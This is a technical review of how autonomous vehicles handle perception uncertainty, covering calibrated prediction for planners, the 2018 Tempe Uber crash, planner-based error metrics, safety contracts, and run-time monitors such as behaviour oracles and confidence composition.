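A planner can account for a network's uncertainty if it receives that information. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, Toubeh and Tokekar (2019) planned paths for a ground robot from aerial photographs. A network labelled each pixel, and each label carried a penalty, such as 1 for road, 5 for vegetation and 140 for a person. The usual planner chooses the path with the lowest total penalty. Theirs did the same after adding a multiple of the network's uncertainty to each pixel's penalty. If this adds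 60 to a pixel labelled "road", the robot goes through the vegetation instead. They found that this could make paths 18% less risky on average, by their own measure of risk. The robot was not a road vehicle, and the method helps only where the network is uncertain about the labels it gets wrong.

### Keeping out of a 95% region

Some planners for road vehicles also use the predictor's uncertainty. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes one that considers several possible paths for each road user. For each path and each future moment, the predictor outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped spread of probability around the expected position. The planner draws an ellipse that should contain the road user's centre with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for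 the size of both vehicles and keeps the centre of its own vehicle outside it.

If the spread is the same in every direction, the ellipse is a circle. The chance that the road user is within *r* standard deviations of the expected position is

P = 1 − e^(−r²/2)

Setting P to 0.95 gives r = √(−2 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.45. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the circle must have a radius of 1.22 metres.

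Now suppose the predictor reports a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, half the true one. The planner draws a circle with a radius of 0.61 metres, which is only 1.224 true standard deviations. The chance that the road user is inside it is

1 − e^(−1.224²/2) ≈ 0.53

So the planner's 95% region contains the road user only about 53% of the time. In general, if the reported standard deviation is *s* times the true one, the region contains the road user with probability 1 − 0.05^(s²).

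| Reported ÷ true standard deviation | Radius of the "95%" circle | Actual chance of being inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 m | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.92 m | 81% |
| 1 | 1.22 m | 95% |
| 2 | 2.45 m | 99.999% |

The chance of a collision is lower than 47%, because most of the positions outside the circle are not on the vehicle's side. If the planned path takes the vehicle right up to the edge of the enlarged region, it can hit the road user at that moment only if the road user is beyond the edge of the circle in the vehicle's direction. The chance of that is at most 0.7% if the reported spread is correct and at most 11% if it is half the true spread. The error therefore makes a collision up to about fifteen times as likely, even though the planner has followed its rule exactly.

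### Braking for nothing

The predictor in the last row of the table can make the car swerve or brake unnecessarily, although it looks very safe. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2.5 metres to the side of the car's centre line. The two half-widths take up about 1.2 metres, so with a correct spread the planner needs 1.22 + 1.2 = 2.42 metres and drives past. If the predictor doubles the spread, the planner needs 3.65 metres, and the car must swerve by more than a metre or brake for a pedestrian who was never likely to step out. Needless braking can cause a crash if another driver is following closely, and the people on board may learn to ignore the car's reactions.

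Too much confidence can have the same result when the detector gives a high score to an object that is not there. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake for such a phantom in each frame:

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Here Δv is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time. For a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead, a car moving at 8 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration is 1.4 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. Averaging this deceleration over the frames that require braking and multiplying by the phantom's duration gives the total speed lost. The 19-second phantom would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, nearly all of its speed, although no single frame required hard braking.

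### Two predictors and one planner

Shah and colleagues studied how much the predictor's uncertainty affects driving. They compared two predictors with almost the same design. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU also receives the detector's probability for each class, so it can account for uncertainty about whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian. The researchers trained both predictors on PUP, a driving dataset that includes those probabilities, and connected each to the same planner. As a baseline, they predicted that every road user would continue at its current velocity.

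They then tested all three in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator in which the other road users react. These are the results when the planner looked eight seconds ahead:

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error (best of five predicted paths) | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Likelihood penalty (lower is better) | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Progress compared with an expert driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
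| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

The likelihood penalty is high when road users go somewhere the predictor assigned a low probability. HAICU had the largest position errors but the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of planner, a realistic spread of predicted positions matters more than an accurate central prediction. This makes sense because the planner steers around the spread.

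The evidence that HAICU outperforms Trajectron++ is fairly strong at eight seconds. At three seconds, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity rule could also be due to chance at both three and eight seconds.

The result for that rule also complicates the conclusion. It used a fixed variance of 0.02, presumably in square metres, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres even for a position eight seconds away. The penalty of 1,720 shows that this is extreme overconfidence, yet the planner drove almost as well with this rule as with HAICU. Shah and colleagues note that many road users in nuPlan keep a nearly constant velocity. The planner also recalculates its path at every step, so it can correct an early mistake about a distant moment before that moment arrives. Overconfidence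 might do much more harm in a test with more sudden turns and crossings.

A larger problem with using the experiment to judge class uncertainty is that nuPlan does not provide the detector's class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its one advantage over Trajectron++ in the driving tests. On PUP, where the probabilities were available, HAICU's position error at eight seconds was 5.00 metres, against 5.62 for Trajectron++. On nuPlan, HAICU was less accurate than Trajectron++. Its better driving score must come from something else it learned in training, and the experiment does not show what that was.

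Shah and colleagues attribute the score to better calibration. The likelihood penalty supports this explanation, but the expected calibration error (ECE) does not. ECE was 0.13 for both predictors at eight seconds, and at three seconds it was slightly lower for Trajectron++ (0.17) than for the other predictor (0.19).

They also changed the spread directly by multiplying each prediction's covariance, which describes the size and shape of the spread, by a factor between 1/4 and 5 before passing the prediction to the planner. A factor of 1/4 halves the standard deviation, as in the 53% example.

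| Covariance factor | Standard deviation | Progress, HAICU | Time to collision, HAICU | Score, HAICU | Score, Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | × 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.27 s | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | × 0.58 | 0.68 | 2.35 s | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | × 1 | 0.60 | 3.19 s | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | × 1.41 | 0.61 | 1.83 s | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 4 | × 2 | 0.60 | 2.37 s | 0.66 | 0.43 |

HAICU scored highest when its spread was cut to just over half the original, which suggests that the original spread was too wide. As expected, shrinking the spread increased progress and reduced time to collision. Widening it lowered the score without improving safety. However, most of these differences are about as large as their standard errors. Shah and colleagues describe Trajectron++ as erratic under scaling, but its overall score falls in much the same way as HAICU's when the spread grows. They do not state how far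 ahead the planner looked in this test.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software calculated in the last seconds. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

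| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
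| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions, so it kept treating her as a new object and never used the several seconds of data that showed her moving steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

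A changing classification is itself a sign of uncertainty, but this software predicted a definite path from each new label. None of those paths crossed the car's until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

At that point the software recognised an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but she was looking down and the software did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

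The lost history probably mattered more than the delay, which gets much of the attention. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Braking at the software's maximum would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if it had taken effect at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been moving at about 35 mph. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before the impact would have been early enough, because the car was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even with both limits.

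The crash therefore involved both kinds of misplaced trust. The software relied fully on wrong predictions for more than four seconds, then held back its response to a correctly detected danger for the next second.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

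According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to stop suppressing emergency braking. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian on a collision course and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own result, on a case its engineers had studied closely. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much the retained history contributed.

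### Judging errors by the plan

Standard detection scores would not have singled out the Tempe error. They count a missed car in front of the vehicle the same as a missed car parked on the far side of the street, and they do not measure how the planner responds. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports perception errors, found by deliberate search, that scored well on perception measures but still made a planner break driving rules. The search proves that such errors exist but does not measure how often they occur.

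One alternative is to measure how much an error changes the plan. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion and colleagues compared a planner's output for the detector's object list with its output for the correct list. When they showed people pairs of detection results for the same scene, people agreed with this measure significantly more often than with the standard ones.

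Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure how an error changes the planner's comparison between its options. They object to judging an error by how much it changes the plan, because a large change may be harmless and a small one disastrous. A car that makes a wide detour around a cone that does not exist loses a few seconds, while one that shifts slightly because it has misjudged the position of a real cone may hit it.

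In one example, a car two metres wide is in the middle of a road six metres wide, with a cone near the left edge. The car can drive on, with a penalty of 10 if it hits a cone, or brake hard, with a penalty of 5. Driving on would miss the cone and incur no penalty, so it is better by 5. But the detector places the cone in front of the car, which makes braking look better by 5, so the car brakes hard even though its path is clear.

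If the detector had instead placed the cone near the right edge, the error would be larger in metres but would not matter, because driving on would still have zero cost. Li and Yang split every error into a part that affects the comparison and a part that does not. In their example, the part that matters accounts for a third of the error by their measure. The method needs a planner with explicit costs, and its ratings are only as good as those costs. If a planner's designers gave too little weight to hitting a cyclist, the method will rate errors about cyclists as minor.

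Kaul and colleagues score errors without using a planner, rating a phantom object by how much it would slow the vehicle and a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen as critical. These scores help engineers decide which failures to examine first, but they can also make a serious failure look mild. The car that went unreported for 16 seconds required braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared because the recorded vehicle slowed down and stopped. A planner that received no report of the car might have kept going.

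The same idea can work during a drive. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a method that samples several scenes consistent with an uncertain observation, plans a path for each, and estimates how much a clearer view would improve the path. If a shape on a distant pavement could be a bin or a child, and the best path is the same either way, the car does not need to spend computing time working out which it is. But the samples come from the detector's own uncertainty, so if it classifies a child as a bin with full confidence, none of the sampled scenes will include the child.

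### Contracts between components

Engineers can also work out in advance how much error each component can tolerate from the one before it. They write this down as an assume-guarantee contract, which lists the conditions a component's inputs must meet and the properties its output is guaranteed to have if they do.

*Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) gives the simple case of one car following another. The contract limits the error in the measured position and speed of the car in front, and the delay of the measurement. Suppose the follower must stay at least 30 metres behind, and the measured position may be wrong by up to 2 metres. The controller must then keep a measured gap of at least 32 metres. If the position error exceeds 2 metres, the guarantee no longer applies.

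Contracts can also set a target for the detector. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool that calculates the share of objects of each class that the detector must find, given a safety requirement for the whole vehicle and what the controllers can guarantee. Suppose a controller stops safely for pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.09 + 0.90 × *d*, where *d* is the share of pedestrians the detector finds. If the vehicle must stop safely 98% of the time, *d* must be at least 98.9%. A developer can test whether the detector meets that target, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the test data.

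Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, apply this reasoning to uncertainty estimates. From a limit on how often the vehicle's cost may exceed a set level, they derive how a predictor's reported uncertainty must relate to its actual error. They argue that an uncertainty estimate has meaning only in terms of how later components use it. An estimate that is too wide may suit a risk-taking planner but leave a cautious one unable to act, so engineers should judge the estimate and the planner together.

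It is difficult to show that a learned component meets its part of the contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used data to do this for a simulated camera-based cruise control. They trained a network to map each reading to the range of true states that could have produced it. If the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead, for example, the range might be 22 to 33 metres. When the range includes a dangerous state, the controller acts on the riskiest one, here 22 metres.

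Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 scenarios, in various weather, in which the original system had become unsafe. It kept the car safe in 33 of them, and trips in those scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to ranges that did not include the true state. The contract had these gaps because it too came from data. The method also depends on knowing which state is riskiest, which is easy for a car ahead, where closer is worse, but much harder for a pedestrian who might step either way.

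### One network from camera to path

All these methods need a point between components where an engineer can see or specify an error. An end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into a path, may not have one. Training determines how much the path depends on each cue that a pedestrian is present, and nobody has specified how much it should. Li and Yang exclude end-to-end models, as does *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*.

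Some end-to-end models still produce detections along the way. UniAD and VAD, the two planners from the earlier tests, output both objects and a map. The path need not depend on these outputs, though people may find them reassuring. VAD planned almost as well with blank images. Even a perfectly calibrated pedestrian score is no evidence that a path is safe if the planner doesn't use the score. Engineers can check whether the path depends on a pedestrian by removing the pedestrian from the images and recording whether the path changes. They would have to repeat this in many scenes, because a path that depends on pedestrians by day may not at night.

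Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia released in late 2025, outputs a path and a written reason for it, such as slowing down for someone at a crossing. People can read and check the reason, but the model generates it as well as the path, so a sentence about a pedestrian does not prove that the pedestrian caused the braking. The removal test is still necessary to check that.

An end-to-end model can also give several paths with a probability for each, but these probabilities are harder to calibrate than detection scores. A detected pedestrian is either there or not, but a car can often pass a parked van safely in several ways, and a recording shows only one of them.

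Even a single network has hand-overs where it connects to other components, such as the Bench2Drive controller that often overrode UniAD's steering. Companies may also add a hand-over on purpose. Nvidia says that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional driving system as a safeguard. To judge whether a path is safe, such a safeguard needs its own estimate of where other road users are, so thresholds, lost tracks and misjudged spreads can cause problems there too.

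## Deciding during a drive whether to trust a component

A developer may know that a detector works badly in thick fog, but that knowledge protects pedestrians only if the vehicle can recognise thick fog during a drive and rely less on the detector until the fog clears. A run-time monitor is software that examines a component's input, output or both during a drive and signals whether the rest of the vehicle should use the output.

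### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Some monitors measure how much an input differs from the training data. Many use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the detector being monitored. It learns to rebuild ordinary streets well and usually rebuilds anything else badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images suggests an unfamiliar input. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* combines autoencoders with conformal prediction. Its tests include a self-driving simulator and open datasets.

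Other monitors predict whether the component will fail. They are harder to build because developers need examples of the component failing, whereas an autoencoder needs only the training images.

A pedestrian detector can work on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. It may find everyone in a street hung with coloured flags for a festival, even if nothing in its training data looks like that street. It may also miss most people in dark coats on unlit roads, even if its training data includes hundreds of examples.

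Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images with these results:

| Images | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 70 | 30 |

A perfect monitor for unfamiliar images would raise 100 alarms, 70 of them unnecessary, and would miss 45 of the 75 failures. A better autoencoder can't improve these figures, because the monitor already detects every unfamiliar image.

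Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, combine the two questions in one score. They wanted the probability that a network has classified an image correctly, and used a lower bound on it:

competency = P(correct, if the image is familiar) × P(familiar)

Competency is the product of the network's confidence score and the probability, estimated by an autoencoder, that the image is familiar. If the confidence score is 0.95 and the probability of familiarity is 0.98, competency is 0.93. With the same confidence score but a probability of familiarity of only 0.10, competency falls to 0.095.

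The test used a simulated lunar vehicle whose network had learned to recognise types of terrain, such as smooth ground and crater edges. The network was then shown astronauts and equipment that were not in its training data. Nearly all correctly classified images scored close to 1, and most unfamiliar ones scored below 0.3. But nearly all misclassified familiar images scored between 0.3 and 1, so their scores overlapped with those of correctly classified images. The score was much better than twelve earlier methods at recognising unfamiliar images, and about as good at recognising mistakes on familiar ones. A mistake about the person in the dark coat would therefore be about as hard to detect as before.

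The formula also counts every unfamiliar image as a failure, even when the network classifies it correctly. That is cautious, but it would make a car slow down for the festival flags. The autoencoder's estimate relies on the network's class probabilities being accurate, which is least likely on an unfamiliar image.

### Searching for damaging raindrops

To predict failures, developers need to know which conditions cause them. They can describe a raindrop on a camera lens, but they can't tell in advance which raindrops will keep a particular network from detecting a cyclist. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) calls such a condition a "known unknown". Cheng, who supervised this dissertation at Michigan State University, later warned of a false sense of trust in learned components.

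Langford's program Enki searches for raindrops that affect a network in different ways. Four numbers describe each raindrop: horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. Enki starts with ten random raindrops and draws each one onto a sample of training images. The network processes the altered images, and Enki records how accurate the network is and which parts of it become active.

Enki then gives each raindrop a novelty score, the average distance between its results and the three most similar results found so far. If the score used only recall, the share of objects that the detector finds, and the three most similar results were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85, a new raindrop with a recall of 0.87 would score about 0.01, while one with a recall of 0.40 would score about 0.46. Enki favours the second, combines its four numbers with those of other high-scoring raindrops, changes some of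 them slightly and tests the results. After 50 generations it has an archive of 50 raindrops with very different effects. In one example, most of the variety came from large raindrops near the centre of the image.

Langford tested Enki on a detector trained on KITTI, a public set of street images. The detector's recall, the share of objects it found, was 88% on unaltered images. Its recall was lower on Enki's test images than on randomly altered images or images from DeepTest, an earlier test generator, as the table shows.

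| Change to the images | Compared with DeepTest | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9.7 points lower | 6.3 points lower |
| Contrast | 8.1 points lower | 3.1 points lower |
| Raindrop | 7.4 points lower | 7.2 points lower |
| All three | 1.0 point lower | 4.9 points lower |

Enki found harder conditions in every comparison, although its lead over DeepTest nearly disappeared when the three effects were combined. The method also works on software that isn't learned. In a simulation of a one-fifth-scale truck, the throttle controller's average squared error was 2.43 on speed commands found by Enki, compared with 1.05 on random commands.

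Enki's search ignores how often each raindrop occurs, so a detector's recall on the resulting images doesn't estimate its reliability in rain. The images are useful for finding weaknesses and retraining. Langford retrained networks with about half of the training images altered. Retraining on either Enki's conditions or random ones improved the accuracy of a network that classifies small photographs when it was tested on altered images. But if a raindrop covers a cyclist completely, the image contains nothing for the detector to find, so retraining can't help and the vehicle needs a warning instead.

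### Training a behaviour oracle

Langford's second program, Enlil, produces that warning. It trains a behaviour oracle, a separate network that uses the camera image to predict how well the detector will perform in the current conditions.

The developer first defines categories of performance. Langford used three:

| Category | Effect of the condition on the detector |
|---|---|
| Object misdetection | Overall recall falls by more than 5% |
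| Pedestrian misdetection | Overall recall holds up, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1% |
| Successful detection | Neither happens |

Enlil then runs a separate search for each category. It discards any raindrop whose effect belongs to another category and favours those that differ most from the ones it has kept. The oracle therefore learns from equal numbers of raindrops in each of the three categories.

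Random sampling would take many more samples to reach this balance. On street images from Waymo's public dataset, random lens flares resulted in object misdetection, pedestrian misdetection and successful detection in a ratio of about 1 to 8 to 50. A developer would need about 24,000 random flares to get 400 of each kind, while Enlil needed 1,409.

For each flare or raindrop, the oracle trains on an altered image, the numbers describing the alteration, and the category. It learns to separate the interference from the street behind it, estimate those numbers, and predict the category from them. An engineer can therefore check the predicted category and also whether the oracle has recognised, for example, a large raindrop left of centre.

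Langford trained oracles for computer-generated fog, lens flare, raindrops on the lens and falling rain, and tested them on images with random examples of each. The table below shows the results with 1,200 training conditions. A false alarm here is a harmless condition that the oracle put in either of the other two categories.

| Dataset and condition | Object misdetection recognised | Pedestrian misdetection recognised | False alarms |
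|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5% | 90.1% | 23.6% |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0% | 75.3% | 15.5% |
| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3% | 79.2% | 11.7% |
| KITTI, falling rain | 89.7% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8% | 81.1% | 23.6% |
| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4% | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0% | 52.8% | 11.6% |
| Waymo, falling rain | 82.1% | 60.7% | 64.0% |

The oracles may be somewhat better at warning than the middle columns suggest, since confusing one kind of misdetection with the other would still produce a warning. That confusion can't explain the false alarms in the last column. In falling rain, the oracles raised an alarm in about two thirds of harmless cases, so a vehicle that acted on every alarm could hardly drive in the rain.

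Langford compared these oracles with others trained on random conditions, and Enlil's had the higher average accuracy in all eight comparisons when the three categories were weighted equally. For lens flare on Waymo's images, Enlil's oracle averaged 67% and the random one 51%. But if the categories occur in the same ratio as in randomly generated flares, 1 to 8 to 50, Enlil's oracle is right about 75% of the time and the random one about 85%. The random oracle gets most of its advantage by nearly always predicting success, and it correctly identified less than 4% of the flares that hid pedestrians. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose an oracle, although a developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each recognised failure.

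### What the oracle's approval means

The oracle predicts how a condition affects recall over a set of images, but it doesn't check whether the detector has missed somebody in the current image. "Successful detection" means only that the weather has lowered recall very little. On unaltered KITTI images, the detector missed 30% of pedestrians and cyclists. The oracle can correctly predict "successful detection" for that detector on a clear day, so the planner cannot treat the prediction as evidence that the road is empty.

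An oracle's predictions also apply to only one version of the detector. If a developer retrains the detector to handle raindrops, the old oracle may keep warning about raindrops that no longer affect it. A new version can have new weaknesses, and the developer must repeat the search to find them.

The weather in these tests was synthetic. Langford includes photographs of real raindrops on which the oracle correctly recognised the drop and predicted possible trouble, but too few to establish a detection rate.

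### Snow for an oracle that knows only rain

Enlil searches only within the ranges that engineers set. Suppose they specified fog, flare and rain, and the car then drives through a puddle that leaves mud on its lens. The oracle has no category for mud, but it still estimates the position and radius of a raindrop and outputs one of its three predictions. If the mud resembles a large raindrop, the warning will probably be correct even though the oracle has treated mud as rain. Falling snow may resemble nothing in the oracle's training data, and the oracle could then predict successful detection with a high score.

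The detector and the oracle can fail together because their data have the same gap. An oracle's 99% accuracy in rain is no evidence of its accuracy in snow, and classifying the detector's output as reliable could increase the danger if the planner would otherwise have slowed down.

An obvious remedy is to add an unfamiliar-input monitor, trained on the same images as the oracle, and to withdraw trust if either raises an alarm. Snow would then trigger the monitor, and a damaging raindrop would trigger the oracle. But false alarms would be more frequent. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%. The combination also fails if the autoencoder happens to rebuild snowy streets well. Engineers can't measure how often that happens across all the conditions they haven't thought of, because they would need a sample of those conditions.

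### From a warning to a change of behaviour

How a vehicle should respond to an oracle's warning depends on what the vehicle is doing. A detector that misses pedestrians is a serious danger outside a school but may matter little in a closed freight yard. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework that checks during operation whether the learned components can still meet the system's goals.

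It does this with a goal model, which breaks the system's overall purpose into smaller goals. For a car, the top goal might be to complete the route without hitting anyone. To meet it, the car must detect people ahead and be able to stop in time. Engineers attach a test to each of the lowest-level goals, for example that the distance sensor is working or that the oracle predicts successful detection.

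While the vehicle drives, the software repeats these tests and works out which higher goals they support. If a raindrop on the camera lens makes the oracle predict that pedestrians will be misdetected, the goal of detecting people fails, and the software looks for another way to meet it. The goal model might allow lidar to replace the camera below 20 km/h, in which case the car slows to below that speed and stops using the camera's detections. When the raindrop runs off the lens and the oracle no longer predicts misdetection, the car can return to normal driving.

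Langford also describes a version with relaxed goals, in which a near miss counts as partly meeting a target. Without relaxed goals, a car that must keep 30 metres behind a lorry would fail the goal at 29.9 metres and change its behaviour needlessly.

The demonstration vehicle was a rover about 30 centimetres long, with a camera, an ultrasonic distance sensor and a touch-sensitive bumper. Its detector had learned to find people and deer from 2,000 images of a controlled test environment. In 500 more images from the same collection, it found 94.8% of the people and deer, and 98.8% of its detections were correct. The ultrasonic sensor could also detect obstacles but could not tell a person from a deer.

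Switching is easier for a small rover than for a road vehicle, because the rover can stop almost at once and nobody is driving behind it. The goal model also adds no information about the detector. Langford and colleagues say the framework should give stakeholders more confidence that the vehicle uses learned components only in conditions like those developers tested. That confidence is justified only to the extent that the oracle can recognise conditions unlike those, and on Waymo's images it correctly identified about half of the raindrops that hid pedestrians.

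### Confidence that a safety proof still applies

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a controller will keep a vehicle safe. Such a proof applies only while its assumptions hold, so a vehicle could monitor those assumptions as it drives.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, begin by working out which assumptions matter at each moment. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. It always needs accurate readings of the pipeline and a correct model of how it responds to steering. If it has detected no obstacle, it also needs the detector not to have missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance must be accurate. Written as a logical formula, the proof applies when

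(no obstacle reported AND nothing missed AND common assumptions) OR (obstacle reported AND obstacle real AND distance accurate AND common assumptions)

Their printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false obstacles, but their explanation supports the version given here. The formula would have to be stricter on a street, because a car that has detected one pedestrian may still have missed another beside her.

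Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) turn such formulas into a single number in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and engineers calibrate it on held-out data. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest combined confidence is the product

C = M₁ × M₂

where M₁ and M₂ are the two monitors' outputs. Suppose a car's monitors give a 0.95 probability that its distance readings are accurate enough and 0.90 that its brakes respond as the proof assumes. The combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

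The proof guarantees safety if all its assumptions hold, so the combined confidence in them serves as an estimate of safety. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out cases where an assumption fails and the vehicle is safe by luck. But it quickly becomes too low to be useful as a proof relies on more assumptions. Ten assumptions at 0.95 each give a combined confidence of only 0.60.

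Multiplying the two monitors' confidences is exact only if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Ruchkin and colleagues' error limits require the assumptions to be independent among cases with the same combined confidence. The limits also require that the combined confidence add no information about an assumption beyond what its monitor provides.

Rain can easily break the independence condition by affecting the distance readings and the brakes together. Take two assumptions with a probability of 0.9 each:

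| How the assumptions fail | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When a proof needs both assumptions to hold, multiplying their confidences errs on the safe side if they share a cause of failure such as rain, because the product is too low. Assuming independence is more dangerous with redundant sensors, because it makes confidence too high. If a car needs only one of its camera and lidar to work, and confidence in each is 0.90, assuming independence gives a 1% risk that both fail. The true risk is 10% if fog always disables both.

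Calibration errors lower the guarantee further. If each monitor's output can be wrong by at most *e* and the combined confidence is C, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least (C − e)². With C = 0.90 and e = 0.05, the guarantee is 72%.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The first, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, was an underpowered car that must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill in time. The second was an underwater vehicle with a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the ECE described earlier for confidence scores, measured here against whether the system stayed safe.

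| Confidence used | Ranking, hill car | Ranking, underwater | Calibration error, hill car | Calibration error, underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Combining the monitors' outputs helped, but on the underwater vehicle, multiplying them was only slightly better than using the first monitor alone. Logistic regression, which learns how to combine the outputs, had the lowest or joint lowest calibration error in both tests. It needs data from both monitors at once, whereas separate teams can build and calibrate the monitors if the outputs are simply multiplied.

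In these tests, the assumptions were unusually good predictors of safety. When they failed, the hill car stayed safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%. But a car's safety proof might assume much more than it needs, such as dry asphalt when the car is going slowly enough to stop on ice. Monitoring that assumption would raise many needless alarms.

The group also tried to make the scores more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. This removed the overconfidence on the underwater vehicle but raised the product's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. It hardly helped on the hill car, where the product still overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the score as an early warning instead of a final decision about safety.

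### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector is untrustworthy for 1% of driving time. A monitor recognises 95% of that time and raises false alarms during 5% of the rest. Over 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector untrustworthy | 57 min | 3 min | 60 min |
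| Detector trustworthy | 297 min | 5,643 min | 5,940 min |
| Total | 354 min | 5,646 min | 6,000 min |

The monitor is right for 57 of its 354 alarm minutes, or about 16%. The detector is trustworthy for 99 times as long as it is untrustworthy, so false alarms during even a small share of the trustworthy time add up to more minutes than the correct ones. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, lowering the chance that the detector is untrustworthy from 1% to about 0.05%.

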